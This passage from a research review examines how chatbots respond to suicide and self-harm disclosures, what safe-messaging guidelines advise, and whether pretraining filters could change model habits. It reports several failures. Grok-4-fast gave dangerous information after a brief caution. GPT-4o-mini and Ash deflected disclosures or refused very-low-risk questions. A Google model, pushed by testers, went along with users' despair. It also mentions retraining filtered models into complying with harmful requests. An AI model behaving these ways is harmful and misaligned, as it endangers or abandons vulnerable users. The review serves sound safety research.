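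The share of replies that received the lowest score ranged from 0.26% to 2.79% across models. These averages are low partly because 60% of the messages showed no sign of a crisis. On messages about self-harm, 17.5% of Grok-4-fast's replies received the lowest score. It often began with a brief caution and then gave the dangerous information.

GPT-4o-mini had a different problem. It often answered a disclosure by saying it was really sorry the person felt this way but couldn't provide the help they needed, and then suggested a professional. For messages about suicidal thoughts, 27% of its replies scored in the middle of the scale, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5-nano, which OpenAI released 13 months later. The newer model's stock reply sometimes began by saying it was glad the person had reached out, and then gave helpline numbers and practical steps.

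All five models had trouble with messages that only hinted at a crisis. One person wrote that they had drafted their farewell letter and asked what else they needed to do before they were gone. GPT-4o-mini replied with a cheerful checklist for leaving a job, even though it had labelled the same message as suicidal when the researchers asked it to sort messages by type of crisis.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a replication study that adds evidence from real use, compared three versions of GPT-5 with Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. On ten test prompts about suicide and self-harm, each repeated 100 times, 0.4% of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 12% of GPT-5's. The later versions did worse than GPT-5, with 44% harmful replies for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2.

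Ash's low figure may partly reflect a reluctance to discuss suicide at all. A separate set of questions included some that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate. All three GPT models answered these directly every time, but Ash did so only 5% of the time. This reluctance would be unhelpful to a researcher or a worried parent.

Stamatis and colleagues then sampled 20,000 real conversations with Ash. A language model flagged 800 that might mention suicide or self-harm, and psychologists read the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed. They found three mentions of self-harm, and none of suicide, where no crisis resources had appeared. The true number may be higher, because nobody read the conversations that the language model didn't flag. The audit mainly checked whether resources appeared, so it offers little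 evidence on how the replies came across.

### Fewer invitations as the conversation goes on

The most detailed study of how a model behaves over several turns is *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, by Judd and colleagues. It covers one open model, OLMo-2-32b, from the Allen Institute for AI in 2025. The researchers recruited 43 US mental-health professionals, including three trainees, to play up to five fictional clients each. Each client made seven statements, and each statement introduced one known risk factor for suicidal behaviour, such as hopelessness, a past attempt or a stressful event. The order differed between clients. The participants put each statement in their own words, sent it to the model and coded the reply before writing the next message.

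Across 829 replies, the model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support. It named a specific resource, such as a hotline, in 41% of replies, and invited the person to keep talking in only 14%.

Invitations also became rarer as the conversation went on. For a message about past self-harm, the statistical model's estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. Clinicians, by contrast, would normally keep the person talking.

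Because every turn added another risk factor, the study can't separate the effect of a longer conversation from the effect of greater risk. The model might invite less conversation as any chat gets longer, whatever the topic. It might also do so because the person seems to be in more danger, which would be more worrying. Researchers could test this by putting all seven risk factors in one opening message, and by placing a single disclosure after six ordinary messages.

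The model's replies also varied with the type of disclosure. On the first turn, it explicitly acknowledged the risk in an estimated 85% of replies about past self-harm but only 27% of replies about past suicidal thoughts. The odds that it offered a specific resource, however, were 27 times as high for suicidal thoughts as for hopelessness. Apparently, the model often gave a hotline without saying why. Someone who receives such a reply might reasonably feel that they had triggered an automatic response.

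The study covers five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, and only one person coded each reply. Still, Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* reports similar gaps in other general-purpose models, which often showed empathy but could fail to acknowledge the risk, give resources or keep the conversation going. The two studies aren't fully independent, because Sentio University employs several members of the OLMo team.

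Researchers also disagree about whether inviting a user to continue is good. In one of the test sets that Stamatis and colleagues used, suggested follow-up questions count as a fault because they can push someone further into a dangerous topic. GPT-5.2 offered them in 90% of its replies to the prompts on suicide and self-harm. These prompts asked for harmful information, while the fictional clients disclosed distress, so both judgements can be right. A developer who trained a model to offer fewer follow-ups of every kind could make it withdraw from people who need to talk.

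### How the replies differ from Reddit's

If models had absorbed the norms of peer support, their replies would probably resemble those of peers. Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human replies in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They collected 24,114 posts and 138,758 human replies, written between 2018 and early 2024, from 55 mental-health communities on Reddit. They gave the same posts to GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-3.1 and Mistral-7B without instructions about style. The main results are for GPT-4-Turbo, but the other two models showed similar trends.

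| Measure | AI replies compared with human replies |
|---|---|
| "I", "me" and similar words | 70% fewer |
| "We", "us" and similar words | 71% fewer |
| "You" and similar words | 39% more |
| Words about the past | 62% fewer |
| Words about health | 207% more |
| Angry words | 90% fewer |
| Swear words | 99% fewer |
| Formality score | 30% higher |
| Empathy score | 19% higher |
| Variety between replies | 57% lower |

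The AI replies were also longer and harder to read. They required about 11 years of schooling to understand, according to a standard formula, compared with 7 for the human replies. In a closer reading of 50 posts, Saha and colleagues found that Reddit members told their own stories, took sides and asked follow-up questions. The models gave balanced lists of advice and often repeated the same suggestions across posts.

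The human replies varied more than the model's partly because thousands of people wrote them, while a single model wrote all the others. A fairer test would compare the model with one prolific commenter.

Software rated the AI replies as more empathic than the human ones, but it measures empathic language, which a model can produce without responding to what the person has said. When a clinical psychologist on the team rated 100 AI replies, the replies averaged 1.8 out of 5 for emotional attunement and 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

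### Which habits look inherited?

These findings make it unlikely that chatbots learned their whole style from peer-support forums. If they had, their replies would be short, informal and full of personal stories, but current chatbots write at length, avoid "I" and sound like a leaflet. They could still have picked up a narrower habit from forums, such as tending not to ask questions.

To say that a stage of training has been *shown* to cause a habit, researchers would have to change that stage and see the habit change with it. An attribution is *plausible* if the available evidence fits it, and *untested* if there is little evidence for it. None of these audits shows where any of the following five habits comes from:

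| Habit | Forum replies | Clinical and helpline pages | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline referral | Untested, and unlikely | Plausible | Plausible |
| Stock sympathy | Untested, and unlikely | Untested | Plausible |
| Withdrawal | Plausible for missing questions | Plausible for missing questions | Plausible, especially for refusals |
| Missed hints | Untested | Untested | Plausible |
| Agreement with despair | Plausible | Untested, and unlikely | Plausible |

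**Hotline referral.** Forums are an unlikely source of this habit, since only about 7% of posts on the old self-injury boards discussed professional help. Models could have learned the wording from the crisis notices common on charity, hospital and newspaper websites. When models mention hotlines, their replies also resemble a notice more than a call. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, a common framework for crisis work is to question, persuade and then refer, but models often skip the question. One reason may be that hotline calls are private, so the web contains the notices but seldom the conversations. Post-training probably determines how often models give the notice, since developers have strong legal and ethical reasons to reward it.

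**Stock sympathy.** Between half and two thirds of the peer replies that Sharma and colleagues scored showed no emotional reaction, but OLMo-2-32b expressed empathy almost every time. A model that copied forums would express it less consistently. The change from GPT-4o-mini's apology to GPT-5-nano's warmer opening suggests that OpenAI revised its post-training, because the web's supply of sympathetic writing can hardly have changed that much in 13 months. This explanation is only plausible, because OpenAI may also have changed the pretraining data.

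**Withdrawal** covers several behaviours that may have different causes. For outright refusals, the internal pattern that Goel and colleagues found points towards post-training but doesn't prove which stage created the habit. The lack of questions is easier to trace to pretraining, because most peer replies ask nothing and a web page about depression can't respond to a reader's answer. But a developer who rewards complete answers would also get a model that asks few questions. Nobody has established why OLMo-2-32b issued fewer invitations as the conversation went on.

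Complete silence is the only form of withdrawal with a clear cause, a content filter. In the DistressBench tests, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, and the records carried a content-filter flag. Forty-six of the conversations got empty replies in all three runs. The filter blocked 34% of attempts at conversations about escalating agitation, but under 1% of those about planning a suicide. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. Either way, the silence came from the system around the model, so changing the pretraining data would not remove it.

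Ordinary web text may explain why models miss some hints that a user is in danger. Suppose that 49 of every 50 people who ask about a farewell letter and a checklist are leaving a job. A model that had learned only to predict text would be right to answer about the job. A counsellor would still ask whether the person was in danger, because a needless question does little harm and missing the fiftieth person could lead to a death. Pretraining doesn't weigh the harm of different mistakes, so post-training would have to teach this. But post-training that rewards direct, helpful answers could make the problem worse. A lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation, since GPT-4o-mini recognised the danger when asked to classify the message.

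**Agreement with despair** was uncommon in the short audits but easier to produce in long conversations. In an extra part of *DistressBench*, testers tried to lead one Google model astray in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. In 15 of them, they recorded that the model went along with a person in crisis instead of intervening. A model could have learned such agreement from forum replies or from post-training that rewards pleasing the user. If it learned from forums, it should agree more readily when a message sounds like a forum post, whereas if it learned to please, it should agree about equally on unrelated subjects, such as a bad business plan.

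Rein and colleagues also have some evidence on whether models leave things out because they can't do better. They showed 22 models one of their own replies next to one that met an item the model had missed, and asked which was better to send. The models usually chose their own. But when shown the missed item and asked which reply met it, they usually answered correctly. Cases like this accounted for 85% of the weight the models had lost, while cases where they couldn't tell the replies apart accounted for only 4%.

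The models therefore seem to judge replies by a different standard from the clinicians'. When a model explained why it preferred a reply without the resources the clinician wanted, it argued in 39% of cases that leaving them out was right. Part of the preference is about style, since models chose the alternative more often when another model had written it (34%, up from 10%). This standard could come from human ratings in post-training, pretraining text, or both.

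### Tests that would settle it

The most direct way to find out when a habit formed is to compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. OLMo-2-32b is a good candidate because its training data and code are public. Researchers would give the same disclosures to copies saved at the end of pretraining, after midtraining and after each step of post-training. They could supply the opening words of a reply, as in the Gemma experiment on models' own outbursts, so that the base model continues a conversation instead of some other document.

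They wouldn't need to rely only on the replies each copy happens to write. They could also prepare two short replies of equal length, one that asks a question and one that gives only a referral, and calculate how probable each copy finds them:

preference for asking = log P(question | message) − log P(referral | message)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives the question three times the probability of the referral. After training on example replies, the question is a tenth as probable as the referral, and later training steps don't change that. The preference would have fallen from 1.1 to −2.3, and training on the example replies would have caused the drop. Researchers should repeat this with many pairs, since a single awkward phrase can change the result.

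If the base model and the finished model share a habit, pretraining might be the source, but post-training might also have produced the habit by itself. Comparing several assistants that different developers have built on one base model would help, because any difference in how they respond to the same disclosure must come from later training or from the product around the model.

Tracing is the search for training documents that influenced a reply. The simplest method is to search the training data for the reply's exact phrases, using an index like the one Altemir Marinas and colleagues built for several European languages. This could show whether a model's crisis notice matches those on charity websites. It works poorly for withdrawal, because when a model doesn't ask a question, there are no words to search for. A common phrase may also match thousands of pages, none of which had much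 influence on the reply.

Influence functions estimate how the probability of a reply would change if one document had counted slightly more in training. They compare how the document adjusts the model's internal numbers with the adjustment that would make the reply more probable. If the two adjustments point in a similar direction, the document probably contributed to the reply. A single page's effect is tiny and hard to estimate, so it would make more sense to add up the estimates for whole groups, such as all r/SuicideWatch threads or all helpline pages.

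Only an experiment that changes the training data can show whether the data causes these habits. Researchers could run midtraining twice from one saved copy of a model, with crisis threads in one run and similar threads about other subjects in the other, rather than pretrain two models from the beginning. Both models would then get the same post-training. If one invited further conversation in 14% of replies and the other in 20%, researchers would need about 610 independent replies from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 1,200 replies in all, compared with the 829 that the OLMo study collected.

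## What do safe-messaging guidelines advise, and how good is their evidence?

A developer who wants to remove harmful crisis talk from a corpus, or add more of the helpful kind, needs a standard for telling the two apart. Warmth doesn't reliably distinguish them, since replies on pro-suicide forums can be warm too. Public-health bodies have long published safe-messaging guidelines on how to talk about suicide without increasing the risk. These are an obvious candidate for that standard, but they are mostly written for journalists and campaigners, and most of the evidence for them concerns people who read or watch the news.

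### Three sets of advice

*Preventing suicide* (2023), a guide for journalists from the World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention, makes 14 recommendations. It advises journalists to say where to find help, give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts. It advises them not to describe the method, name the place, report the details of a suicide note, or give the story undue prominence. They should also avoid reducing a death to a single cause or using language that romanticises suicide, makes it seem normal or presents it as a solution. The remaining recommendations cover celebrity deaths, interviews, headlines, pictures and journalists' own wellbeing.

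In the United States, the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Safe and Effective Messaging for Suicide Prevention* gives nine guidelines that overlap with WHO's but add advice to list warning signs and mention effective treatments for mental health problems. The text is fairly old, and the center's *Suicide Prevention Month Ideas for Action* (2025) directs campaigners to newer frameworks.

Some of this advice works badly in conversation. The center warns against presenting suicide as common, explaining that "suicidal ideation is not normal" because most people do not seriously consider suicide. On a poster, this message might keep readers from thinking that people in trouble usually turn to suicide. But someone who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts could take it as a judgement on them. Peer supporters often say instead that they have had such thoughts too.

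The Australian #chatsafe guidelines come closer to conversation because they advise young people who use social media, including those who want to reply to a suicidal peer. Robinson, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely*, used the Delphi method, in which panels of experts vote on proposals over several rounds. They drew 284 proposals from 73 publications and put them to 43 professionals and 27 young people. A proposal passed if at least 80% of each panel rated it essential or important. If it narrowly failed, the panels saw how everyone had voted and rated it again. The panels considered 305 proposals, including some suggested by their own members, and accepted 171.

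The resulting guide encourages young people to ask directly, with questions such as "Do you feel suicidal?", and offers several ways to respond to the answer. It also says that it is fine not to reply at all. The young panel wanted the guide to tell people always to reach out to someone they were worried about. The professionals rejected this, partly because they feared young people would take on too much responsibility.

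Robinson, Thorn and colleagues (2023), in *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online*, repeated the exercise with 29 professionals and 74 young people, most of whom had experience of self-harm or suicide. The new version's 191 items cover self-harm as well as suicide. For instance, they advise against comparing scars and suggest urging people to seek professional help where appropriate. In the first round, the young panel strongly supported posting first-aid advice for injuries, but the professionals did not. Such advice is common on self-harm forums, so a developer who followed the professionals would have to discourage posts that many peers value.

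This time, neither panel endorsed asking directly about suicide. The guide discloses this but still explains why asking is not unsafe. Robinson and colleagues suggest that useful items can fail if they don't suit most situations. A failed vote is therefore weak evidence that advice does harm, and a successful vote shows only that the panels agreed, not that the advice helps anyone.

All three sets of guidelines are about suicide, and only #chatsafe also covers self-harm. A developer would need other guidance for conversations about eating disorders.

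### Stories that harm and stories that protect

WHO distinguishes two effects of media stories. The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after reports of suicide. It is named after the title character of Goethe's 1774 novel, who dies by suicide. The Papageno effect is the protective effect of stories about getting through a suicidal crisis. It is named after a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who becomes suicidal but changes his mind when others remind him of the alternatives.

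The best evidence for the Werther effect comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, found 31 studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports. They based these results on the 20 with a lower risk of bias:

- After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over four weeks.
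- When the reports gave the celebrity's method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).
- For each additional article about suicide in general, suicides rose by 0.2% (−0.3% to 0.8%), typically over a single day.

The last result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the true effect were at the top of the range, ten more articles would mean about 8% more suicides. General coverage also mixes harmful and protective stories, which may cancel each other out.

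The studies followed whole populations, so they don't show whether the people who died had seen the reports. Their results also varied widely, and there were signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Still, the larger rise in suicides by the celebrity's own method is hard to explain without the reports, because hardship or the time of year would probably have affected other methods just as much. The advice to leave out the method therefore has the strongest support.

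Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022), in *Is the narrative the message?*, looked at whole stories instead of single details. They classified 6,367 articles from the Toronto media between 2011 and 2014. They counted 2,882 as harmful because the articles reported a celebrity's suicide, or reported another person's suicide and gave the method. They counted 355 as protective because the articles included something like a message of hope and did not mention any suicide or attempt. Over the following four weeks, suicides in the city tended to rise or level off after harmful articles and fall after protective ones. Suicides changed little after the remaining 3,130 articles.

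This design can't isolate an article's effect very well. Toronto's media published about 14 harmful articles a week, so the four weeks after a typical protective article would have included about 55 harmful ones. Protective articles also became more common, from 54 in 2011 to 130 in 2014, so if suicides changed over those years for other reasons, the change could look like an effect of the articles.

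A randomised trial avoids these problems. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* (Niederkrotenthaler, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2021) reports one with 172 adults in Vienna, nearly all of them in hospital. Of these, 92 were randomly assigned to read an interview with someone who had prepared for a suicide attempt but called a crisis line and recovered. The other 80 read about a local environmental campaign. Both articles briefly promoted the crisis line.

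A week later, among the 99 patients with affective disorders, such as depression, those who had read the interview had slightly fewer suicidal thoughts than those who had not (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations). Among the 73 patients with other diagnoses, suicidal thoughts increased slightly straight after reading the interview (by 0.19 standard deviations). The paper is inconsistent about whether this increase was statistically significant. Across both groups, the interview lowered people's mood and made them more willing to call a crisis line, but neither effect lasted the week.

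Earlier trials with the general public and online volunteers also found that stories of hope and recovery reduced suicidal thoughts. The Vienna trial suggests that the same story can help one person slightly and unsettle another. A chatbot rarely has a user's diagnosis, so a developer should be wary of training it to answer every disclosure with a recovery story. The trial also excluded patients at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so it can't show how such stories affect the people in most danger.

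### Do guidelines change what people write, or how many die?

*Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies from 11 countries that compared reporting or suicides before and after the release of guidelines. The risk ratios below compare the share of articles that followed each recommendation before and after the release. A ratio of 1.33 means the share was a third higher afterwards.

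| Recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 13 | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 |
| Don't describe the method | 12 | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Don't reduce a suicide to a single cause | 10 | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 | 0.92 to 13.10 |
| Report how people cope | 7 | 2.04 | 0.83 to 5.03 |

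Only the first three show clear improvement. The two largest ratios are too uncertain to establish any change, and small studies may have inflated the ratio for single causes. Reporting did not clearly improve on any of the other recommendations.

Only three of the studies, one from Austria and two from Canada, measured suicides. Their combined ratio is 0.97 (confidence interval 0.84 to 1.11), so the guidelines could have been associated with anything from a 16% fall in suicides to an 11% rise. The three results also differed far more than chance would explain, so their average means little. The largest fall was in Austria, particularly in regions where journalists had worked closely with the people behind the guidelines. Scotti Requena and colleagues conclude that guidelines are unlikely to do harm and may do good. That conclusion is reasonable given what the guidelines recommend, but three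 studies can't establish it.

Much of this research comes from a small group of researchers. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler of the Medical University of Vienna co-led the writing of WHO's guide and co-authored both meta-analyses, the Toronto study and the Vienna trial. Such overlap is common in a specialised field and doesn't make the results wrong, but the studies are less independent of each other than a reader might assume from their number.

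### From an audience to one person

A newspaper article reaches thousands of people, and its writer can't tell which of them are vulnerable. It makes sense to leave out anything that might hurt a few of them, because the others lose little. But someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die has already raised the subject, so a reply that avoids it doesn't protect them and may make them feel ignored.

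The Virginia Department of Health's *Safe Messaging* calls it a myth that talking about suicide can cause an attempt, but urges care in public reporting because of the risk of contagion. These positions are compatible because a conversation about suicide can be safe even when dramatic front-page coverage is unsafe. A classifier trained only on the media guidelines might fail to distinguish the two and give lower scores to any reply that speaks openly about suicide.

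Many professionals still fear that asking about suicide could plant the idea. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that 65% of research ethics committee members in a 2015 survey worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. In *Practitioners' perspective*, a 2025 study of cancer-care staff, one participant disagreed on a questionnaire that asking could plant the idea, but expressed that fear in an interview. According to *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, UK professionals may also hold back because they don't feel confident about how to ask or what to say next.

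The evidence on whether asking about suicide does harm is fairly reassuring. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* describes a randomised trial by Gould and colleagues in which school students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than those who did not. Among students already at high risk, those who had answered the questions were less distressed than those who had not. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* tested repeated questions over four weeks and found no sign that they made suicidal thoughts worse on average, although a few participants reacted badly. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* cites meta-analyses that reach a similar conclusion, and adds that people often don't mention suicidal thoughts unless someone asks.

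This supports the clinical advice to name the risk and keep talking. But in these studies, researchers or clinicians asked the questions, and they could arrange help if someone said yes. A chatbot usually can't, and none of the studies tested one. The studies also measured only the effect of being asked, so they provide no evidence about what a helper should say after the person answers.

Professionals in the #chatsafe study worried about the burden on a young person who might hear a frightening answer. That objection applies less to a chatbot, because a language model doesn't need that protection. The permission not to reply also makes no sense for a model. The harder problem is what happens after the person says yes, because a chatbot can't come round or call someone as a friend could.

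### Turning the advice into labels

To use any of this advice on training text, a developer would have to turn it into labels that a person or a program can apply. Some labels describe what a document contains, while others help judge whether a reply answers a particular message well.

| Label | What the guidelines say | Strength of evidence | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method detail | Leave it out | Strongest of the six, though from population studies of celebrity deaths | Both |
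| Recovery story | WHO: report how people have coped | Mixed; small benefits for some people, possible harm to others | Document |
| Single-cause explanation | WHO: don't reduce a suicide to one factor | Weak; guidelines slightly change reporting, but the effect on suicides is unclear | Document |
| Encouragement to seek help | Say where and how to find it | Limited; willingness to call a crisis line rose only briefly | Both |
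| Plain disclosure of distress | #chatsafe advises on how to share it safely | Little direct evidence | Document |
| Direct question about suicide | In #chatsafe in 2018, not endorsed in 2023; not among WHO's recommendations | Fairly good that asking is safe when professionals do it; untested for chatbots | Reply |

Recovery stories suit documents in which people describe their own experience, but a model has no recovery of its own to describe. The label for encouragement suits both documents and model replies. However, a reply that gives only a helpline number would receive that label, so a developer should also check whether the reply invites the person to keep talking.

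The single-cause label would cause problems if applied to conversations. People in distress often blame one thing, such as a breakup or a debt, and it would be cold to correct them for oversimplifying. The guideline is meant to stop journalists from presenting suicide as the natural result of an event. The fault to look for in a reply would be agreeing that the breakup leaves the person no way out except suicide.

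Plain disclosure needs its own label so that nobody mistakes it for encouragement, which could happen under Mendu and colleagues' definitions. A developer could then keep the disclosure and judge each reply to it individually.

### Can anyone apply the labels reliably?

Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Self-Harm and Suicide Contagion Effects of the Blue Whale Challenge*, checked by hand whether 60 YouTube videos about a supposed online suicide game followed the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's nine guidelines. There is little evidence that the game exists. The two coders' chance-corrected agreement was 0.66, which is good enough to be useful, but they still disagreed on many cases.

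Most of the videos were meant to warn people, but 90% did not highlight effective treatments, 78% did not encourage people to seek help, and 75% gave too much detail about victims or methods. The first two faults are omissions, which are a poor basis for judging short texts. A typical comment on r/SuicideWatch is too short to list warning signs, mention treatments and say where to find help, so it would fail several guidelines even if it were kind and sensible.

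Metzler, Baginski and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Potentially Harmful and Protective Suicide-Related Content on Twitter*, tested whether software could do the labelling. They labelled 3,202 tweets containing suicide-related terms, first by type of message, such as a personal story, a news report or a call for action, and then by whether the tweet presented only the problem or also some way of coping. They then trained several classifiers on these tweets, including one based on BERT, a Google language model that is tiny by today's standards.

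On tweets it had not seen before, BERT chose the right one of six categories 73% of the time. Its precision and recall varied a good deal among the five categories of interest:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts or attempts, with no sign of coping | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Coping | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Awareness of the problem | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Prevention | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Reports of a suicide | 0.75 | 0.77 |

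Prevention messages were the easiest to find, probably because they use stock phrases and often give a helpline number. Disclosures were the hardest, and BERT missed more than half of them. Some tweets it wrongly labelled as disclosures were jokes, exaggerations or song lyrics. It also confused disclosures with recovery stories, which often describe a suicidal past at length before turning hopeful. BERT labelled one widely shared tweet as suicidal, although it described a long suicidal crisis that ended with a degree and a full-time job.

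The scores would probably be lower in practice. Metzler and colleagues collected extra examples of rare categories, so coping tweets made up 6.6% of the test set but only about 2.6% of a random sample. If BERT's false-alarm rate stayed the same, its precision for coping tweets would fall from 76% to about 55% in the random sample. In ordinary web text, where most pages don't mention suicide, precision could be even lower.

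A larger, more recent model would very likely make fewer outright mistakes, but some of the difficulty comes from the categories themselves. When two people labelled a new set of tweets, their agreement with each other was 0.70, while their agreement with BERT was 0.60 and 0.63. Many of the disputed tweets were ambiguous, such as those that mentioned past suicidal thoughts and only implied that things had improved. Developers would have to decide how to treat such cases before expecting any model to label them consistently.

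The experiment covers only half of the labels a developer would need. Its categories roughly match recovery stories, encouragement to seek help and plain disclosure, but none cover method detail, single-cause explanations or direct questions. It also classified each tweet without the surrounding conversation. A classifier would need the preceding message to label a reply, because "I understand, and I hope you find peace" is kind to someone who is grieving but dangerous to someone who has just described a suicide plan.

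## What is gained and lost by filtering crisis talk out of pretraining?

The simplest way to handle text labelled as harmful is to leave it out of the corpus. Filtering works well for specialised knowledge but less well for ways of talking to people, and much of what goes wrong in a crisis conversation comes from how the model talks.

### How a filter decides

Most filters score each document, often by estimating the probability that it belongs to an unwanted category, and remove those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more of the unwanted text, which raises recall, but it also removes more harmless text, which usually lowers precision.

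O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter for biology text that someone could misuse. They used a language model to extract technical terms from research papers on the subject and kept 6,178 of them. The first step flagged any document with at least two of these terms. On a mixed test set, it caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were unwanted. A classifier could then check the flagged documents. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, the two steps together removed about 2% of the documents for the last phase of pretraining, and at 0.0105 they removed about 5%. The researchers preferred removing too much to missing something dangerous.

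A word list helps filter biology text because specialists use terms that few other people do. Crisis talk has much less vocabulary of its own. "I don't want to be here any more" could appear in a plea for help, a recovery story or a post that urges others to die. A post can also incite suicide using only gentle, ordinary words.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains 3,000 pages of pleas and recovery stories and 100 pages that encourage suicide. With a high threshold, a filter might catch 60 of the 100 harmful pages and wrongly flag 3% of the 3,000 other pages, or 90. With a low threshold, it might catch 95 and wrongly flag 20%, or 600, so the developer would lose about six useful pages for every harmful one removed. In biology, the wrongly flagged pages were mostly other scientific texts, and the corpus had plenty of those, but here they would be the pages that show what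 distress looks like and how people get through it.

Existing filters rely heavily on individual words. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists and two classifiers on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read. That figure probably overstates the usual error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the filters disagreed. The audit didn't cover crisis talk, but it shows how easily a filter can remove text that a human reader would consider harmless.

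Filters for particular personal harms are still not standard. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual or otherwise explicit text and sensitive personal data from the model's pretraining corpus, but leaves tailored detection of "individual harms" for future training.

### What filtering removes well

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), some on filtered data and one on everything. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about the removed subject, leaving out questions that other models could answer by guessing from the options. The unfiltered model got 43% right, and the filtered models got 34% to 37%. In a harder version, where the model rated each answer without seeing the others, the unfiltered model got 36% and the filtered models got 24% to 27%, about the same as guessing.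 Filtering hardly changed average scores on general tests.

The loss was also hard to reverse. The researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, and the models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Post-training often leaves knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring it back, whereas a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

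*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead of whole documents. It tests two techniques on medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In loss masking, the model reads the flagged tokens but isn't trained to predict them, so it doesn't learn to write them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model can't read them.

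For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens damaged the related subject of biology less than filtering documents did. Token filtering also removed far more medical ability. The largest model trained with token removal, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about a thirtieth for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

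Token filtering would suit forum threads better than document filtering. If one comment in a thread of 30 gives instructions for suicide, a document filter must keep or drop the whole thread, while a token filter could remove that comment and keep the disclosure and the other replies. Rathi and Radford worked with educational web pages and did not test this on conversations.

These experiments support filtering out information about methods, which consists of specific facts. A model that hasn't learned those facts can't reveal them late in a long conversation or after a brief caution, as Grok-4-fast often did. But this filtering has three difficulties.

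Some of the facts in crisis talk also appear in medical references and safety warnings, so a filter broad enough to remove them all could make a model much worse at answering health questions. When Rathi and Radford used token filtering to remove medical content, their models' answers to common health questions scored roughly ten times lower for correctness. They intended this result, but it shows the danger of filtering too broadly.

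When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, their filtered models could use it well. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore still find and repeat dangerous details, so the developer would also need to check its search results and replies.

A filter for crisis talk would also start with noisy labels, because people who label suicide-related text disagree fairly often. When Rathi and Radford randomly reversed some of their classifier's decisions, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering noticeably less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text and training a larger model, but the lower threshold removed more useful text and made the models worse at other things.

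### Can a filter remove a manner of replying?

Filtering could reduce harmful replies from a base model. In the earlier invented mixture of three sources, the model encouraged harm in about 15% of its replies to a message in insider language, because pro-self-harm forums had 35% of the weight. If a filter removed 90% of the text from those forums and nothing else, their weight would fall to about 5% and the share of replies encouraging harm to 3%. Even if the filter also wrongly removed a fifth of the peer-support text, that share would be only slightly above 3%.

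This calculation assumes that a model can learn to encourage harm only from forums where people do so, but O'Brien and colleagues give a reason to doubt that. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for propensities that require no special facts, such as being rude or trying to comply with harmful requests.

One study compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one of which was trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt that contained examples of compliance. Larger models may behave differently.

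Agreeing with a user's despair looks much more like a propensity than like knowledge, because tragic fiction or a general habit of agreeing could produce it even without crisis talk in the data. Filtering might make such replies less common without making them hard for the model to produce. Adding examples of good behaviour may help more, since in *Alignment Pretraining*, text about well-behaved AI improved the models' behaviour more than filtering alone did.

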